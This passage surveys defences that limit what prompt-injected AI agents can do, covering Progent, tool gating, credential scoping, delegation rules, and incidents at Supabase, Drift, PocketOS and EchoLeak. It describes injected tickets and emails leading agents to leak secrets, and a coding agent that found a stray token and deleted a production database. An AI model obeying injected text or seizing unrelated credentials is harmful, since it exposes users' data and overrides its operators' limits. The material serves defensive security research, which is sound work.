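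The filter cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. The exact size of the drop is unclear because Debenedetti and colleagues give the undefended model's rate for the same attack as 57.7% in one table and 47.7% in others. The filter did well because many of the user tasks only required reading data, while most of the attacker's goals required writing or sending something.

In about 107 of the 629 test cases (17%), however, the tools that the user's task needs are also enough to carry out the attack, so even a perfect filter would make no difference. About 47 attacks still succeeded with the filter in place. If all of them were among the 107, attacks there succeeded about 44% of the time, close to the rate without a defence. Debenedetti and colleagues do not publish that breakdown, but it is roughly what one would expect of a defence that removes tools and leaves the model just as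 susceptible to injected instructions.

AgentDojo also describes two situations that the filter handles badly. Sometimes the agent cannot know which tools it needs until it has seen the result of an earlier call. And if a user gives the agent several tasks in one long conversation, an injected instruction can tell it to wait until a later task brings the right tool. The benchmark had no cases of the second kind, so the 7.5% does not reflect them.

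### How Progent controls arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a research system from two University of California campuses, extended the check from tool names to arguments. Its policy is a list of rules much like the invoice agent's. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, check the length of a list, or match text against a pattern, and a rule can combine them with "and", "or" and "not".

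For each call, Progent checks the tool's forbidding rules before its allowing ones. The first rule whose conditions hold decides whether the call goes through. If none holds, Progent blocks the call. After blocking a call, Progent can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message, which is the option Shi and colleagues used in their tests. The message gives the reason for the refusal, repeats the user's original request and suggests trying other tools or arguments. This can steer a hijacked agent back to its job, but it could also show the agent which argument to change to get past the rules.

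People can write rules by hand, which then apply to every task. For example, a hospital might forbid its records assistant from ever deleting a database. Progent also asks a language model to write rules for a single task, based on the user's request and the list of tools. The model writes the first version before it sees any outside content, so an attacker can't influence that version.

That first policy can be too permissive or too restrictive. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to send money to Apple, based on past transactions. The agent does not know Apple's account number at first, so the policy has to permit any recipient. After a lookup tool returns the number, Progent can restrict payments to that account. In another example, an agent collecting employees' hobbies from Slack finds a link to someone's blog and needs a browsing tool that the first policy left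 out.

Changing the policy midway is risky, because the new information may come from an attacker. Progent handles this in two stages. A language model first decides whether the latest call might justify an update, and it makes that decision without seeing the call's result. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy. Ordinary software then compares the two versions. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* permits. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

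*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that it permits nothing the old one refused. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Anything else is an expansion and needs approval, which may come from a person or from a standing setting. To make the comparison, Progent uses a solver, a program that searches for a call that the new policy would permit and the old one would not. Between approvals, therefore, the agent's permitted calls can only shrink.

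This guarantee covers the size of the set, but a smaller set can still be the wrong one. In the Apple example, suppose an attacker's text persuades the policy-writing model to restrict payments to the attacker's account. The old policy permitted every recipient, so the change counts as a narrowing and takes effect without approval. Shi and colleagues assume that the lookup tool returns only trusted data, and the update's safety depends on that assumption as much as on the solver.

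### What Progent achieved in tests

The main tests used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues let the agent use harmless read-only tools freely and left everything else to generated policies. They also approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. On the second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, they gave the system no handwritten rules.

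| Test | No defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, first generated policy, never updated | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, policy updated, every expansion approved | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 39.9% | 0% |
| ASB, generated policies | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ASB, handwritten policies | 70.3% | 0% |

The figures are attack success rates. Utility fell only slightly by comparison. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) quotes figures from the paper's second version, in which the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3% with generated policies. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person asked to approve expansions would not be interrupted constantly.

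In the first row, a policy written once, from the request alone, removed most of the successful attacks. Adding updates lowered the attack success rate from 2.5% to 1.0%. The tool filter did worse in the same comparison because it either removes a tool or allows it with any arguments.

The zero attack success rates depend on people who know what to look for. In the AgentDojo test with human review, Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address, but real users may not recognise such an address. On ASB, the generated policies mostly failed when an attack tool's name and description closely matched those of a legitimate one. The handwritten rules relied on extra human knowledge about which tools to trust.

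*LivePI* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model. Adding seven custom rules to the built-in ones cut attack success to 0% against an OpenClaw agent that ran GPT-5.3-Codex and had access to email, firewall settings and cryptocurrency wallets. The researchers wrote the custom rules for the risks in their own test environment, so the result shows that a few simple rules can cover known dangers. Attacks on something the rules omit would be a harder test.

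Shi and colleagues also left two of AgentDojo's travel goals out of all their experiments. In both, the attacker tries to make the agent choose one legitimate hotel over another, which no permission limit can prevent. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of Progent, but the two goals account for 40 of the original benchmark's 629 cases. A user who cares about every kind of manipulation should expect a rate above 1.0%.

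Shi and colleagues also tested Progent against attackers who knew about it. Some injected texts told the policy-writing model to permit all tools, and an automated attack program called AgentVigil searched for better wordings. They report that these attacks raised the success rate only slightly, even when every expansion was approved. Three kinds of attack are a weak test compared with the searches that Nasr and colleagues ran against other defences. Progent's structure does give some reason for confidence, though, because an attacker must both fool the agent and have a policy that permits the call.

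Progent did less well in an independent rerun by Yu and colleagues in 2026, which used its public code on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, was both agent and policy writer. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. With only 16 tasks, the true drop in task completion could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 31 percentage points. Under attack, the agent completed 52.1% of users' tasks with Progent and 64.9% without it. Yu and colleagues work for a company, Corners, and were comparing Progent with their own system. They could test only the generated policies, because the public code includes no handwritten ones.

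Their explanation of the failures is convincing, whatever their interest. Progent let through 16 of 288 attacks, and 12 of those came from two tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month". In the other, the user names a file that contains the bill. Neither request mentions an account number, so a policy written from the request cannot restrict payment to the right recipient, and the attacker's account passes the check.

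Yu and colleagues' own system takes its rules from a written company policy instead, and allows payments only to recipients whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also refused to pay a legitimate payee whose details appeared only in the bill. In 8 of the 288 attacks, the agent still made an injected payment to somebody the account had paid before, which is the same problem as with Northgate Power in the invoice example.

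*Ajar* (2026) measures how much unneeded authority a defence leaves open, which attack success rates miss. Its score, over-privilege leakage, comes from test calls that the defence should deny. Progent scored 0.10 with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions and 0.13 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Freezing the first policy raised the score by more than half with Sonnet and by about a quarter with Haiku, which makes updates look more valuable than they did in Shi and colleagues' table. When an update restricts a tool to the resource the agent has just read, it blocks arguments that the task will never use and leaves open the one it is about to use. The updated policies still allowed some calls they should have denied, and they blocked others that tasks needed. Progent permitted every required call in only 70 of 92 tasks with Sonnet and 64 with Haiku.

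### Hiding high-risk tools until needed

Progent checks a tool call after the model has written it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, which keeps a dangerous tool off the model's list until the task needs it and someone has authorised its use.

Each tool is described by the facts it requires and the facts it produces. A tool for sending email might require a draft and produce the fact that the agent has sent an email. Planning software uses these descriptions to find a route from the current facts to the user's goal, and gives the model only what it needs for the next step. Each tool also has a risk label. Tools that change or send something also need an authorisation fact, such as confirmation of the recipient, before the software offers them to the model. If no trusted source can supply that fact, the software withholds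 the tool and asks for help.

The planner prefers safer routes. It scores each route as

number of steps + *λ* × total risk,

where a tool's risk is 0, 1 or 4 and the operator chooses *λ*. Compare a single high-risk step with a safe route of three steps. With *λ* = 0.25 the risky step scores 1 + 1 = 2, which beats the safe route's 3, so the planner picks a tool that the gate then withholds, and the task stalls. With the default of *λ* = 2 the risky step scores 9 and the planner takes the safe route. In Iyer and Babu's tests, setting *λ* too low let no attacks through, but it did reduce the share of tasks completed from 100% to 89%.

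They tested the method with seven hosted models on 80 tasks they had designed to make a dangerous tool look attractive. They compared it with their own earlier filter, which showed the agent the tool needed next regardless of risk. Injected instructions produced a high-risk call in 25% of trials under that filter and in none with gating. The gated agents still completed every task that legitimately needed a high-risk tool.

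All seven models got the same scores, which suggests that the experiment measured the gate and very little about the models. The 25% is the 20 tasks out of 80 in which Iyer and Babu had planted a dangerous shortcut. They also supplied each task's goal directly, whereas a real system would have to extract it from the user's message. The method has not been tested on AgentDojo or any other independent benchmark.

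Iyer and Babu acknowledge two further limits. The protection disappears if an attacker's text can create the authorisation fact, and attack success returned to 25% when they allowed this. The gate also does not check arguments. In their email tasks, reading the message confirms the recipient and makes the sending tool visible to the model. By then the model has read whatever the sender wrote, and the gate does not stop it from sending the reply somewhere else. To prevent this, a builder would need argument rules behind the gate.

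### Tools that can do almost anything

All these methods rely on a tool's name indicating roughly what it does. The name `send_money` does this, but the name of a shell tool doesn't, because a shell is a text interface for running almost any command on a computer. With a single tool called `run_command`, an agent can read files, delete them, install software and upload data. This counts as one operation under the method used in the GitHub example, but it carries nearly all the authority of the account it runs under. A tool that accepts raw SQL has the same problem, since one permission covers both looking up an order and erasing the customer table.

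*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose only tool ran one shell command per turn, on 40 tasks such as debugging and deploying software. Across 19 models, many of them small or old, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. Rules for what can be passed to such a tool are hard to write, because a command can be almost any text and legitimate commands look much like malicious ones.

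In the same tests, telling the model to ignore injected commands cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a subset of tasks chosen because they were vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such an instruction would still work against an attacker who adapts to it.

Nguyen and colleagues also replayed successful attacks against two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, which offer separate structured tools. Only 22% of the attacks worked again. Narrower tools may explain part of the drop, but the products differ from the test agent in other ways. Some decline was also likely because the replayed attacks were chosen for having worked once. And GPT-4o-mini completed only about a fifth of its tasks in Claude Code, so some attacks may have failed because the agent was failing at most of what it tried.

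Builders often limit an agent to a list of approved shell commands. Such a list is hard to get right because many harmless-looking programs can start others. Approving `find`, for example, allows more than file searches, because one of its options runs any command on each file it finds. A list can also help attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ariel Fogel said that allow-lists had streamlined some attacks because the commands the agent needed were already approved. The attacker's command then runs without an approval request that might have alerted someone. The article does not identify a specific incident.

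Replacing the general tool with narrow ones is more reliable where the job allows it. An agent that answers questions about deliveries could have a tool that accepts an order number and returns a delivery date, with the SQL fixed in ordinary code. A coding agent's shell is harder to replace, because users want the agent to run commands that nobody listed in advance. Its builder has to limit the shell from outside, by restricting the files, credentials and network addresses it can reach.

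### Permitted calls that add up

A policy that checks each call separately can allow a series of calls whose combined result its author would have forbidden. Under the invoice policy, a dishonest supplier on the approved list could inject an instruction to pay it £480, and the agent could make that payment forty times in an afternoon. Each payment would comply with the policy, but the firm would lose £19,200. The same can happen with information. A support agent must be able to look up a customer's record, so a hijacked one could look up all 50,000 in turn.

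Progent's language does not directly address the aggregation problem, since the conditions in its rules refer only to the arguments of the current call. Iyer and Babu acknowledge the same weakness in their risk labels, which can't capture a danger that arises only from a sequence of tools.

The usual reply is to count. A rate limit restricts how many calls an agent may make in a period, and a total limit restricts the sum of their effects, such as the money paid or the records read. Suppose the policy allows at most *c* pounds per payment, *r* payments per hour and *B* pounds in any 24 hours, and that it takes *T* hours for somebody to notice and stop the agent. The loss is then at most the smaller of

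*c* × *r* × *T* and *B* × (*T* / 24, rounded up).

With *c* = £500, *r* = 4 and *T* = 48, the rate limit alone allows a loss of £96,000. A total limit of £2,000 a day reduces it to £4,000. The rate limit mostly gives a person time to react, so it achieves little if nobody is watching. The total limit caps the loss at *B* a day even then, but the loss keeps growing until somebody intervenes.

To enforce a running total, the enforcement point must keep a record of earlier calls, which creates new ways for the limit to fail. If each conversation has its own counter, an attacker who can start ten conversations gets ten allowances, so all the agents that draw on one bank account should share a counter. The software must also reserve the amount before the payment runs. Otherwise, two calls that arrive together may both be approved against the same remaining £500. A limit that resets at midnight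 lets an attacker use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after, so the limit should apply to any 24-hour period rather than to a calendar day.

The owner has to set the daily payment limit above the total for the busiest legitimate day, or the agent will stop in the middle of the month-end payment run. On a quiet day, an attacker could then steal a large amount without reaching the limit. Separate limits for each supplier would reduce that amount, but somebody would have to maintain them. An attacker can also use up the limit so that genuine invoices go unpaid, which costs the firm less than theft but may still hurt it.

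Limiting the number of calls also works only when more calls do more harm. A single call can delete a database or reveal a password, and a limit of one call per day would permit it. Such a limit would not have stopped the GitHub attack either, because the attack needed only some file reads and one pull request.

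## Limiting credentials and delegated identity

The credentials an agent can reach largely determine what a hijacker can do with a shell. The receiving service checks the credential on every request, so the credential's limits apply even if the agent has bypassed the enforcement point.

### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can sign in as its user, under its own identity, or with both identities on each request. Signing in as the user takes the least work, and the GitHub assistant did this. The agent can then reach everything the user can, and nobody reading the logs can tell its actions from the user's.

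Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the consultancy KloudStax, rules out this option in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He would give every agent its own identity and then ask whether it does a job for the business or a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets works across all customers, so it acts as itself, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. An agent that changes infrastructure usually works for a particular engineer. Each of its requests should also carry the engineer's identity, and the agent may then do only what both of them may do:

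*P*(effective) = *P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent),

where *P* is a set of permitted operations on resources. Suppose the engineer runs the web servers but has no access to payroll.

| Operation | Engineer | Agent's own identity | Agent working for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change to the web servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apply a change to the web servers | Yes | No | No |
| Propose a change to the payroll system | No | Yes | No |

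A hijacked agent cannot apply changes to the web servers, although the engineer can. The engineer cannot reach the payroll system through the agent either, which prevents the confused deputy problem that Hardy described.

In Microsoft's identity platform, an app using delegated permissions can never have more privileges than the signed-in user, according to Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application*. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* gives the example of an app with permission to update every profile in an organisation. An ordinary employee who runs it still can't edit everyone else's profile. If an administrator runs it, the app can edit every profile, so an injected instruction could change any of them.

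Limiting an agent to the intersection of its permissions and the user's therefore helps against injection only where the agent's permissions are narrower. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of information security at the data-access vendor Immuta, argues for narrower agent permissions. He would treat agents as lower-trust identities because they may find uses for a permission that nobody foresaw when granting it.

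### Stolen credentials and misused ones

A thief can copy a credential and use it elsewhere, and a hijacked agent can misuse a credential without anyone copying it. Some mechanisms limit only one of these risks.

| Mechanism | Limits theft or its effects? | Limits misuse during the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow OAuth scope, or a token for one resource | Yes | Yes |
| Token exchange | Only if the new token is narrower | Only if the new token is narrower |
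| Short lifetime | Yes, once the token expires | Very little |
| Token tied to one machine | Yes | No |
| Credential that can only be narrowed when passed on | Yes, for the narrowed copy | Yes, for the agent that receives it |
| Proxy that attaches the secret | Yes | Only if the proxy also checks requests |

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives an access token, whose scope might allow reading mail but not sending it. A service can also issue a token that works for only one resource, such as a single project. Both limits apply to anyone who holds the token, including a thief or a hijacked agent.

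Access tokens usually expire, but many programs also hold a refresh token, which they use to get new ones. Microsoft describes refresh tokens as long-lived, and its consent page presents the permission to use them as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". Thakker warns that storing a refresh token beside a short-lived token undoes the benefit of the short lifetime.

A short token lifetime does little against a hijacked agent, even one that can't reach a refresh token. The agent can do damage while the token is valid, and if the system renews tokens for as long as the task runs, the attacker can use the renewed tokens too. Tying a token to the machine or container that requested it makes a stolen copy useless elsewhere, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent, which uses the token from that same machine or container.

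Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that names both the user and the program acting for the user. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) explains that the new token can record a chain of acting parties and restrict who may act for whom. The token exchange standard does not define how much the scope should shrink at each step, so it mainly helps with accountability, by letting an investigator see which agent acted and for whom.

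With a credential proxy, the agent never holds the secret. In an example from the documentation of the software company ZenML, an agent sends a request for an internal wiki to a small proxy program, which adds the wiki's token and passes the request on. *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, from Infisical, a vendor of software for managing secrets, lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain as companies that have adopted versions of this design. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model*, also from a vendor, states that an injection can still prompt a call the agent should not make, even though it cannot extract a secret the agent never held.

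### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent (the orchestrator) often hands parts of a task to other agents (sub-agents). If a sub-agent receives the orchestrator's credential, an attacker who hijacks the sub-agent gains all of the orchestrator's authority.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a sub-agent that should analyse documents but tries to write to the user's mailbox. The attempt would succeed with an inherited credential but fails in the proposed architecture, because the sub-agent can do only what every party in the chain may do, and analysing documents does not require writing to a mailbox.

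Some designs build this rule into the credential. In *InterSAGE* (2026), the agent's developer declares the maximum permissions the agent may have, and the company operating it grants a subset of them. The credential is signed, and anyone passing it on can only remove permissions. The receiving software checks the signatures and allows only the permissions included in every set. An attacker who takes over the operator's systems still cannot grant the agent permissions beyond those the developer declared.

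To check that one scope is narrower than another, software needs an ordering of scopes. Read access is clearly narrower than read and write access, but it is less obvious whether permission to deploy a website includes managing its domain names. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) acknowledges that this ordering remains domain-specific, so someone has to define it for every service.

Narrowing a sub-agent's permissions also cannot protect data that the sub-agent may legitimately send out. *DelegateGuard* (2026) includes a proof that a permission check cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders if it ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends. Such a check cannot distinguish a harmless message from a stolen customer list, so it must allow both or refuse both.

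### The narrowing rule in *Bounded Agents*

Xabier Muruaga, an independent researcher, published the most detailed test of these ideas in August 2026. His system, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), keeps a signed record of each agent's scope in software outside the model. A scope *S* has four parts: the permitted resources *R*, the permitted types of action *A*, the permitted classes of data *D*, and the forbidden combinations of actions *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the parent's scope with the scope defined for the sub-agent's role:

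*S*(child) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂),

where 1 marks the parent and 2 the role. Permissions can only drop out along the chain, and prohibitions can only accumulate. Because the software does this calculation, a hijacked orchestrator cannot give a sub-agent more than it has itself.

APC also gives each session a budget for damage. Every resource has a score from 0 to 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard damage would be to reverse, and how sensitive the data is. Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer record and 0.88 for a production database. An agent can reach a resource only if its score fits within the session's remaining budget.

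By default, a sub-agent's ceiling is 0.7 times its parent's. If the orchestrator starts with a ceiling of 1, the sub-agent's is 0.7, which is slightly too low to access the customer record. Whatever the parent has already used also counts against the sub-agent's ceiling. If the orchestrator has spent 0.40 on the team document, the sub-agent has 0.30 left and can access only the calendar entry.

Muruaga proves that a sub-agent cannot reach a resource that its parent could not. The proof relies on the fact that neither the set of resources nor the remaining budget can grow through delegation. Both can stay the same, though, so a builder who gives every role the same broad scope gains nothing from the theorem. The theorem also compares each sub-agent only with its own parent, so sub-agents working in parallel, such as those paying from one bank account, need a shared counter.

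### Testing APC with a compromised model

Most tests of defences do not show whether an attack failed because of the permissions or because the model did not follow the injected text. Muruaga removed this ambiguity by inserting the malicious tool call himself. He ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 609 AgentDojo combinations of user task and attack, waited each time for the model's first legitimate tool call, and then inserted the call that the benchmark lists as the attacker's goal.

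| Type of attack | Success with no defence | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the environment | 0% |
| Deleting or destroying | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The undefended figures fall short of 100% because some inserted calls needed information that the agent had not yet collected.

APC stopped most attempts to send data or money out by forbidding certain combinations of actions. For example, an agent that has read confidential documents may not send an external message in the same session unless the declared task calls for both. Against the other attacks, APC relied mainly on comparing each action with the declared task. Of the eighteen attacks that still succeeded, twelve created a calendar event during a task that also involved writing, and APC could not distinguish the event from the task's own writing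 because it classed both as writing. Four others deleted a file, which APC allowed because Muruaga had not listed reading followed by deleting as a forbidden combination.

Inserting the calls directly is a stronger test than relying on the model to be fooled, but "fully compromised" overstates it. The calls came from a benchmark written without APC in mind, and Muruaga acknowledges that the test leaves out attackers who adapt, as a real hijacker could after a refusal. He separately wrote 23 attacks with full knowledge of the system. Only one got through, by reading the data in one session and sending it in another. Nobody else has published an attempt to break the system.

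AgentDojo also uses a single agent, so its results provide little evidence about delegation. The evidence for the narrowing rule is the proof and 99 scenarios that Muruaga wrote himself, with chains of two to eight steps. All 99 behaved as expected, which is a reasonable check for programming errors but can't replace a trial with real groups of agents.

On InjecAgent, another benchmark, APC blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list of forbidden pairs, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the attacks aimed at direct harm succeeded, because each needed only one permitted action with harmful arguments, and APC does not check arguments.

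These controls also stopped some legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack fell by 13.9 percentage points when APC refused every action that needed a person's approval. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person was available to approve those actions.

Muruaga then ran Progent, the rule-based system that checks arguments, on AgentDojo with the same model and handwritten policies. No attack succeeded against either system. The agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks with Progent, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% with APC and simulated approval. Progent's average completion rate, weighted by the number of cases, was 1.6 points higher, within the 2-point difference that Muruaga had decided beforehand to count as a tie.

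Both systems scored zero, so the comparison cannot rank them, especially as the model may have refused some of the injections unaided. The comparison also used a version of Progent that predates the solver that separates narrowings from expansions. For a single agent, APC has shown no advantage over Progent. Any advantage would appear in chains of agents, since Progent's guarantee covers how one agent's permissions change over time. Muruaga did not compare the two systems on chains.

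### Supabase: a database role exempt from the rules

In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on Supabase, a database platform whose tool server lets agents run SQL. Many applications on such platforms depend on row-level security, database rules that determine which rows each user may see. Willison (2025) relays the scenario, in which a developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to read a private table called `integration_tokens` and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent does so, and the attacker reads the secrets in the support thread.

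The agent was connected through `service_role`, to which the row-level rules do not apply. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes that its tool server "bypasses" row-level security and says the database enforces the rules in full, but concedes that the server was operating at a higher privilege in this case. The disagreement is mostly about wording because, as the access-control vendor Pomerium explains, the agent never used a role that the rules covered.

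Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only connection limited to one project. Read-only access would have stopped the agent from writing the secrets into the ticket, though it could still have read them. Limiting the connection to one project would not have helped, because the tickets and the secrets were in the same database. A role that could read only the ticket table would have kept the secrets out of the agent's context. In September 2025 Supabase was still planning tokens with permissions for individual tools and data. Supabase said no customer had reported a leak through the tool server, and advised developers never to connect agents to production data.

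### Drift: the reach of standing tokens

The theft of tokens from Salesloft, a sales software company, shows what an attacker can do with credentials that an AI product holds for its customers, although it involved no prompt injection. Salesloft's chatbot, Drift, kept OAuth tokens that connected it to customers' accounts on Salesforce, where companies store sales and support records. Attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott.

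*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google advisory, reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. They exported customer accounts, user lists and support cases in bulk, then searched them for passwords and for access keys to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a data platform. A token that could only read support cases could therefore still help an attacker get into systems that the token itself had no permission to access. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

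Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft asked customers that day to reconnect the two products without saying that anyone had stolen tokens. Short-lived access tokens would not have been enough, because the attackers also had refresh tokens. Tying the tokens to Drift's own machines would probably have helped more, because the attackers' addresses that Larsen and colleagues list include rented cloud servers and exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

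The attackers also used tokens for Drift's email product, but these worked only for the Google Workspace accounts that customers had specifically connected, so the attackers could not use them to open other accounts in the same organisation. Larsen and colleagues described the number of accounts accessed as "very small".

### PocketOS: an old token on disk

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page records that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Nobody had attacked it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent hit a credential mismatch, searched for another token and found one in an unrelated file.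 It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, in nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domain names and did not know it could delete volumes. Railway confirms the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API accepted the request because the token was valid, and that the token gave access to everything in the account.

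Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. He is right about environments and resources, and a token for staging alone would have prevented the deletion. But the token was for managing domain names, which presumably belonged to the live service, so the narrowest token that would work might have been one for the production environment. Nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that such a token could not delete volumes. He mentions more detailed permissions only for OAuth, which Railway designed for outside apps.

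A short token lifetime would have helped here, because the token was left over from an earlier job and would already have expired. But if Crane had issued a five-minute token for the task itself, it would still have been valid throughout the deletion, which took less than ten seconds. With a proxy, there would have been no token on the disk to find.

Tom's Hardware also reported that Railway recovered the data, but by then PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old backup, and its customers had spent a Saturday without current bookings. Railway changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions made through its dashboard already did. The change limits the loss from a mistaken or malicious deletion without reducing the token's permissions.

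### Coarse scopes and obliging proxies

A builder can request only the scopes that a service offers, and these may be broader than the agent needs. In Microsoft Graph, a program that runs without a signed-in user can hold the `Calendars.ReadWrite` permission, which Microsoft says lets it create, read, update and delete events in all calendars. An agent given this permission to add bookings for one meeting room could also delete the chief executive's appointments, unless an administrator restricts it by other means.

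A proxy can compensate for a credential's broad scope by refusing some requests before it attaches the credential. If it attaches the credential to whatever the agent sends, it becomes a confused deputy itself, as Thakker told Help Net Security. He adds that a proxy concentrates authority by holding many agents' secrets. If those agents share one credential behind the proxy, no one can tell from the logs which of them acted. The agent must also identify itself to the proxy, and if it uses a token that works from anywhere, an attacker can steal that token instead of the credential.

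The PocketOS request went to a single web address that accepts many different commands, and the instruction to delete the volume was in the request body. A proxy that checked only the address would have attached the token. To allow changes to domain names but refuse the deletion, the proxy would have had to read the command and apply a rule that someone had already written.

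## Limiting data access and outgoing channels

To steal data, a hijacked agent must read something worth taking and send it where the attacker can see it. Let *R* be the amount of private data the agent can read while the attacker controls it, and *C* the amount its outgoing channels can carry in that time. Then

data stolen ≤ min(*R*, *C*).

Completely removing either an agent's data access or its outgoing channels prevents data theft. Smaller reductions help less than the formula suggests, because a password is only a few characters long and may be worth more than a thousand documents.

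### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that direct the agent to send them the private data. External communication includes loading an image from a website or showing the user a link to click.

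The GitHub assistant got all three parts of the trifecta from a single tool server. Users can also create the trifecta by combining products that are safe separately, such as a tool that reads their email and another that fetches web pages. Neither vendor can fix that combination, so Willison advises users to avoid it.

He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. That is often the capability users would miss least, since they generally use an assistant because it can read their data and other people's messages.

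The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no outgoing channel can still delete files or corrupt records if an attacker's instructions reach it, which is why a later variant, the Agents Rule of Two, also counts the ability to change outside systems as a risk.

### Limits on what the agent reads

An assistant that answers questions about a company's documents usually relies on retrieval, in which search software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Before adding them, the software should discard any passage the user isn't allowed to open. If the builder instead gives the model everything and tells it to keep some passages secret, an injected instruction may cause it to reveal them. The search index also needs current permissions, or an employee who has lost access to a folder may still get answers from it.

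Databases can apply the same limit to rows. A row-level rule adds a condition to every query, such as `customer_id = 4182`, so an agent that asks for the whole customer table receives only that customer's rows, however it words the SQL. Software outside the model must supply the customer number, and the agent must connect through a role that the rules cover. The agent in the Supabase demonstration connected through a role that they didn't cover.

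A builder can limit file access by giving the agent one folder per task. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this arrangement in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. The user chooses a workspace folder, and the code can reach only that folder and a settings folder on the user's computer. Folders can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. A shortcut inside the folder can point to a file outside it, so the real path needs to be checked, as with the invoice agent's file paths.

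Filtering by the user's rights is the weakest of these limits against injection because the attacker wants files that the user can open, as in the GitHub attack. Suppose an employee can open 40,000 documents and asks a question that five of them answer. An agent that inherits her rights can also read the 39,995 it doesn't need. She has probably forgotten most of them, but the agent can search them all in seconds.

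A narrower limit might restrict the search to one project or a folder she selects. The agent will then miss an answer stored somewhere she did not think to include. Companies accept broad access largely because finding forgotten documents is one of the main uses of such an assistant.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, leak an employee's data. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

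According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Copilot could search the mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chat history on a user's behalf. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could read whatever the user could. The user's permissions therefore already limited its access.

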